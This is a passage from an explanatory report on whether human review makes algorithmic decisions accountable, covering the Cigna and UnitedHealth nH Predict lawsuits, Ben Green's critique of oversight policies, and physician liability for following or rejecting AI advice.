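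In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims against Cigna and allowed others to continue. The customers' insurance plans stated that a medical director would determine whether care was necessary. The judge was not persuaded by Cigna's argument that this wording allowed a director to let an algorithm decide.

The second case concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to end payment early, overruling the patients' doctors. They also allege that it pressed employees to meet a target of keeping patients' stays close to the prediction. If that is true, an employee's agreement with the program is not evidence that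 they reached their own judgement.

UnitedHealth replied that physicians, not nH Predict, decide on coverage, using the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. It described the program as a guide that helps staff and families plan care. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims because Medicare law takes precedence over them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed because the company had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Neither his ruling nor the one in the Cigna case decided whether the allegations were true.

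The lawsuit against UnitedHealth also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. But according to the same lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong refusals could be far below 90%. With so few appeals, hardly anyone would have checked the other 9,980 refusals. Because of this selective-labels problem, the company can't use the absence of appeals as proof that its reviewers were right either.

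### Whether human review excuses a flawed tool

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, a claim that experiments with planted errors partly support. He also argued that the policies make it easier for a government to adopt a tool that is too inaccurate or unfair to use, because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that person instead of its own decision to buy the tool.

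Green wrote about governments, but his argument also applies to insurers. An insurer's board might refuse to let a faulty risk score set prices by itself, but accept the same score if an underwriter is there to correct it, even if she has no time to do so.

He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. An insurer's regulator could require similar evidence, such as results from tests with errors planted in simulated files, before giving the insurer any credit for human review.

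Defenders of human review usually reply that a named reviewer keeps someone answerable. A patient can ask a physician for her reasons, and a licensing board can discipline the physician. The board can't discipline a program, and the program's developer may be several contracts away from the patient. A human reviewer can also consider arguments that the developer didn't anticipate.

The two lawsuits give this reply some support. In both, the judge let claims continue partly because the insurer had promised that a professional would decide. The requirement therefore gave customers more to enforce, even if, as they allege, the promised review did not happen.

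But holding a reviewer answerable is useful only if she could have decided differently. Someone who must handle a claim every few seconds, or keep within a target set by the software, can supply little more than a name. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Green's proposal is compatible with having a named reviewer, because a regulator could hold the reviewer responsible for her judgement on the case and the institution responsible for her workload, her information and the choice of tool.

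### Who is liable when a clinician follows or rejects advice

In the United States, a patient who sues a physician for malpractice generally has to show that the physician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent physician would have done, and that this caused the injury. Using AI doesn't change that test. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies it to physicians who follow or reject a system's advice. The table simplifies that analysis and covers only cases in which the patient was harmed.

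| | The physician follows the advice | The physician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice was standard care** | Probably not liable | Probably liable if the alternative fell below the standard |
| **The advice departed from standard care** | Probably liable | Probably not liable, even if the advice was right |

A physician is legally safest when she gives standard care, whatever the system recommends. This incentive protects patients from unusual advice that is wrong, such as a tenfold overdose, but it also discourages physicians from following unusual advice that is right, where a model might add the most. The standard of care can change. If most physicians come to rely on a good dosing program, one who ignores it without a reason may eventually fall below the standard.

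Jurors may be more forgiving than this analysis suggests. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge hypothetical physicians who had harmed a patient. Participants judged physicians more reasonable if they had accepted an AI system's advice to give standard care. Physicians who rejected advice to give unusual care gained no similar protection. If real juries react the same way, fear of a lawsuit would push physicians towards following the advice, even when they doubt it. Overriding the system also leaves a record that the patient's lawyer can find.

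Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and for choosing or maintaining a tool carelessly. In the United States, suing the software's developer is often harder. Courts there have long allowed drug and device manufacturers to meet their duty to warn patients by warning the physician, and a software developer might argue that the same applies to a treatment recommendation. The EU is making it easier to sue developers. Its new product-liability rules count software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a developer of defective software won't be able to reduce what it owes a patient by pointing out that a physician also made a mistake.

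In underwriting, the insurer is normally liable because it issues the policy and must obey anti-discrimination laws. The underwriter is more likely to lose her job than to be sued.

Developers' policies also assign responsibility. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the customer's business was responsible for the accuracy of what it delivered. Under the version that takes effect in November 2026, the qualified person who reviews the output "remains responsible" for that accuracy. A contract between a developer and a hospital can't by itself make a physician liable to her patient, because courts apply their own rules on negligence. But the policy now names the reviewer rather than the organisation, even though the organisation decides how many cases she has to review in a day.
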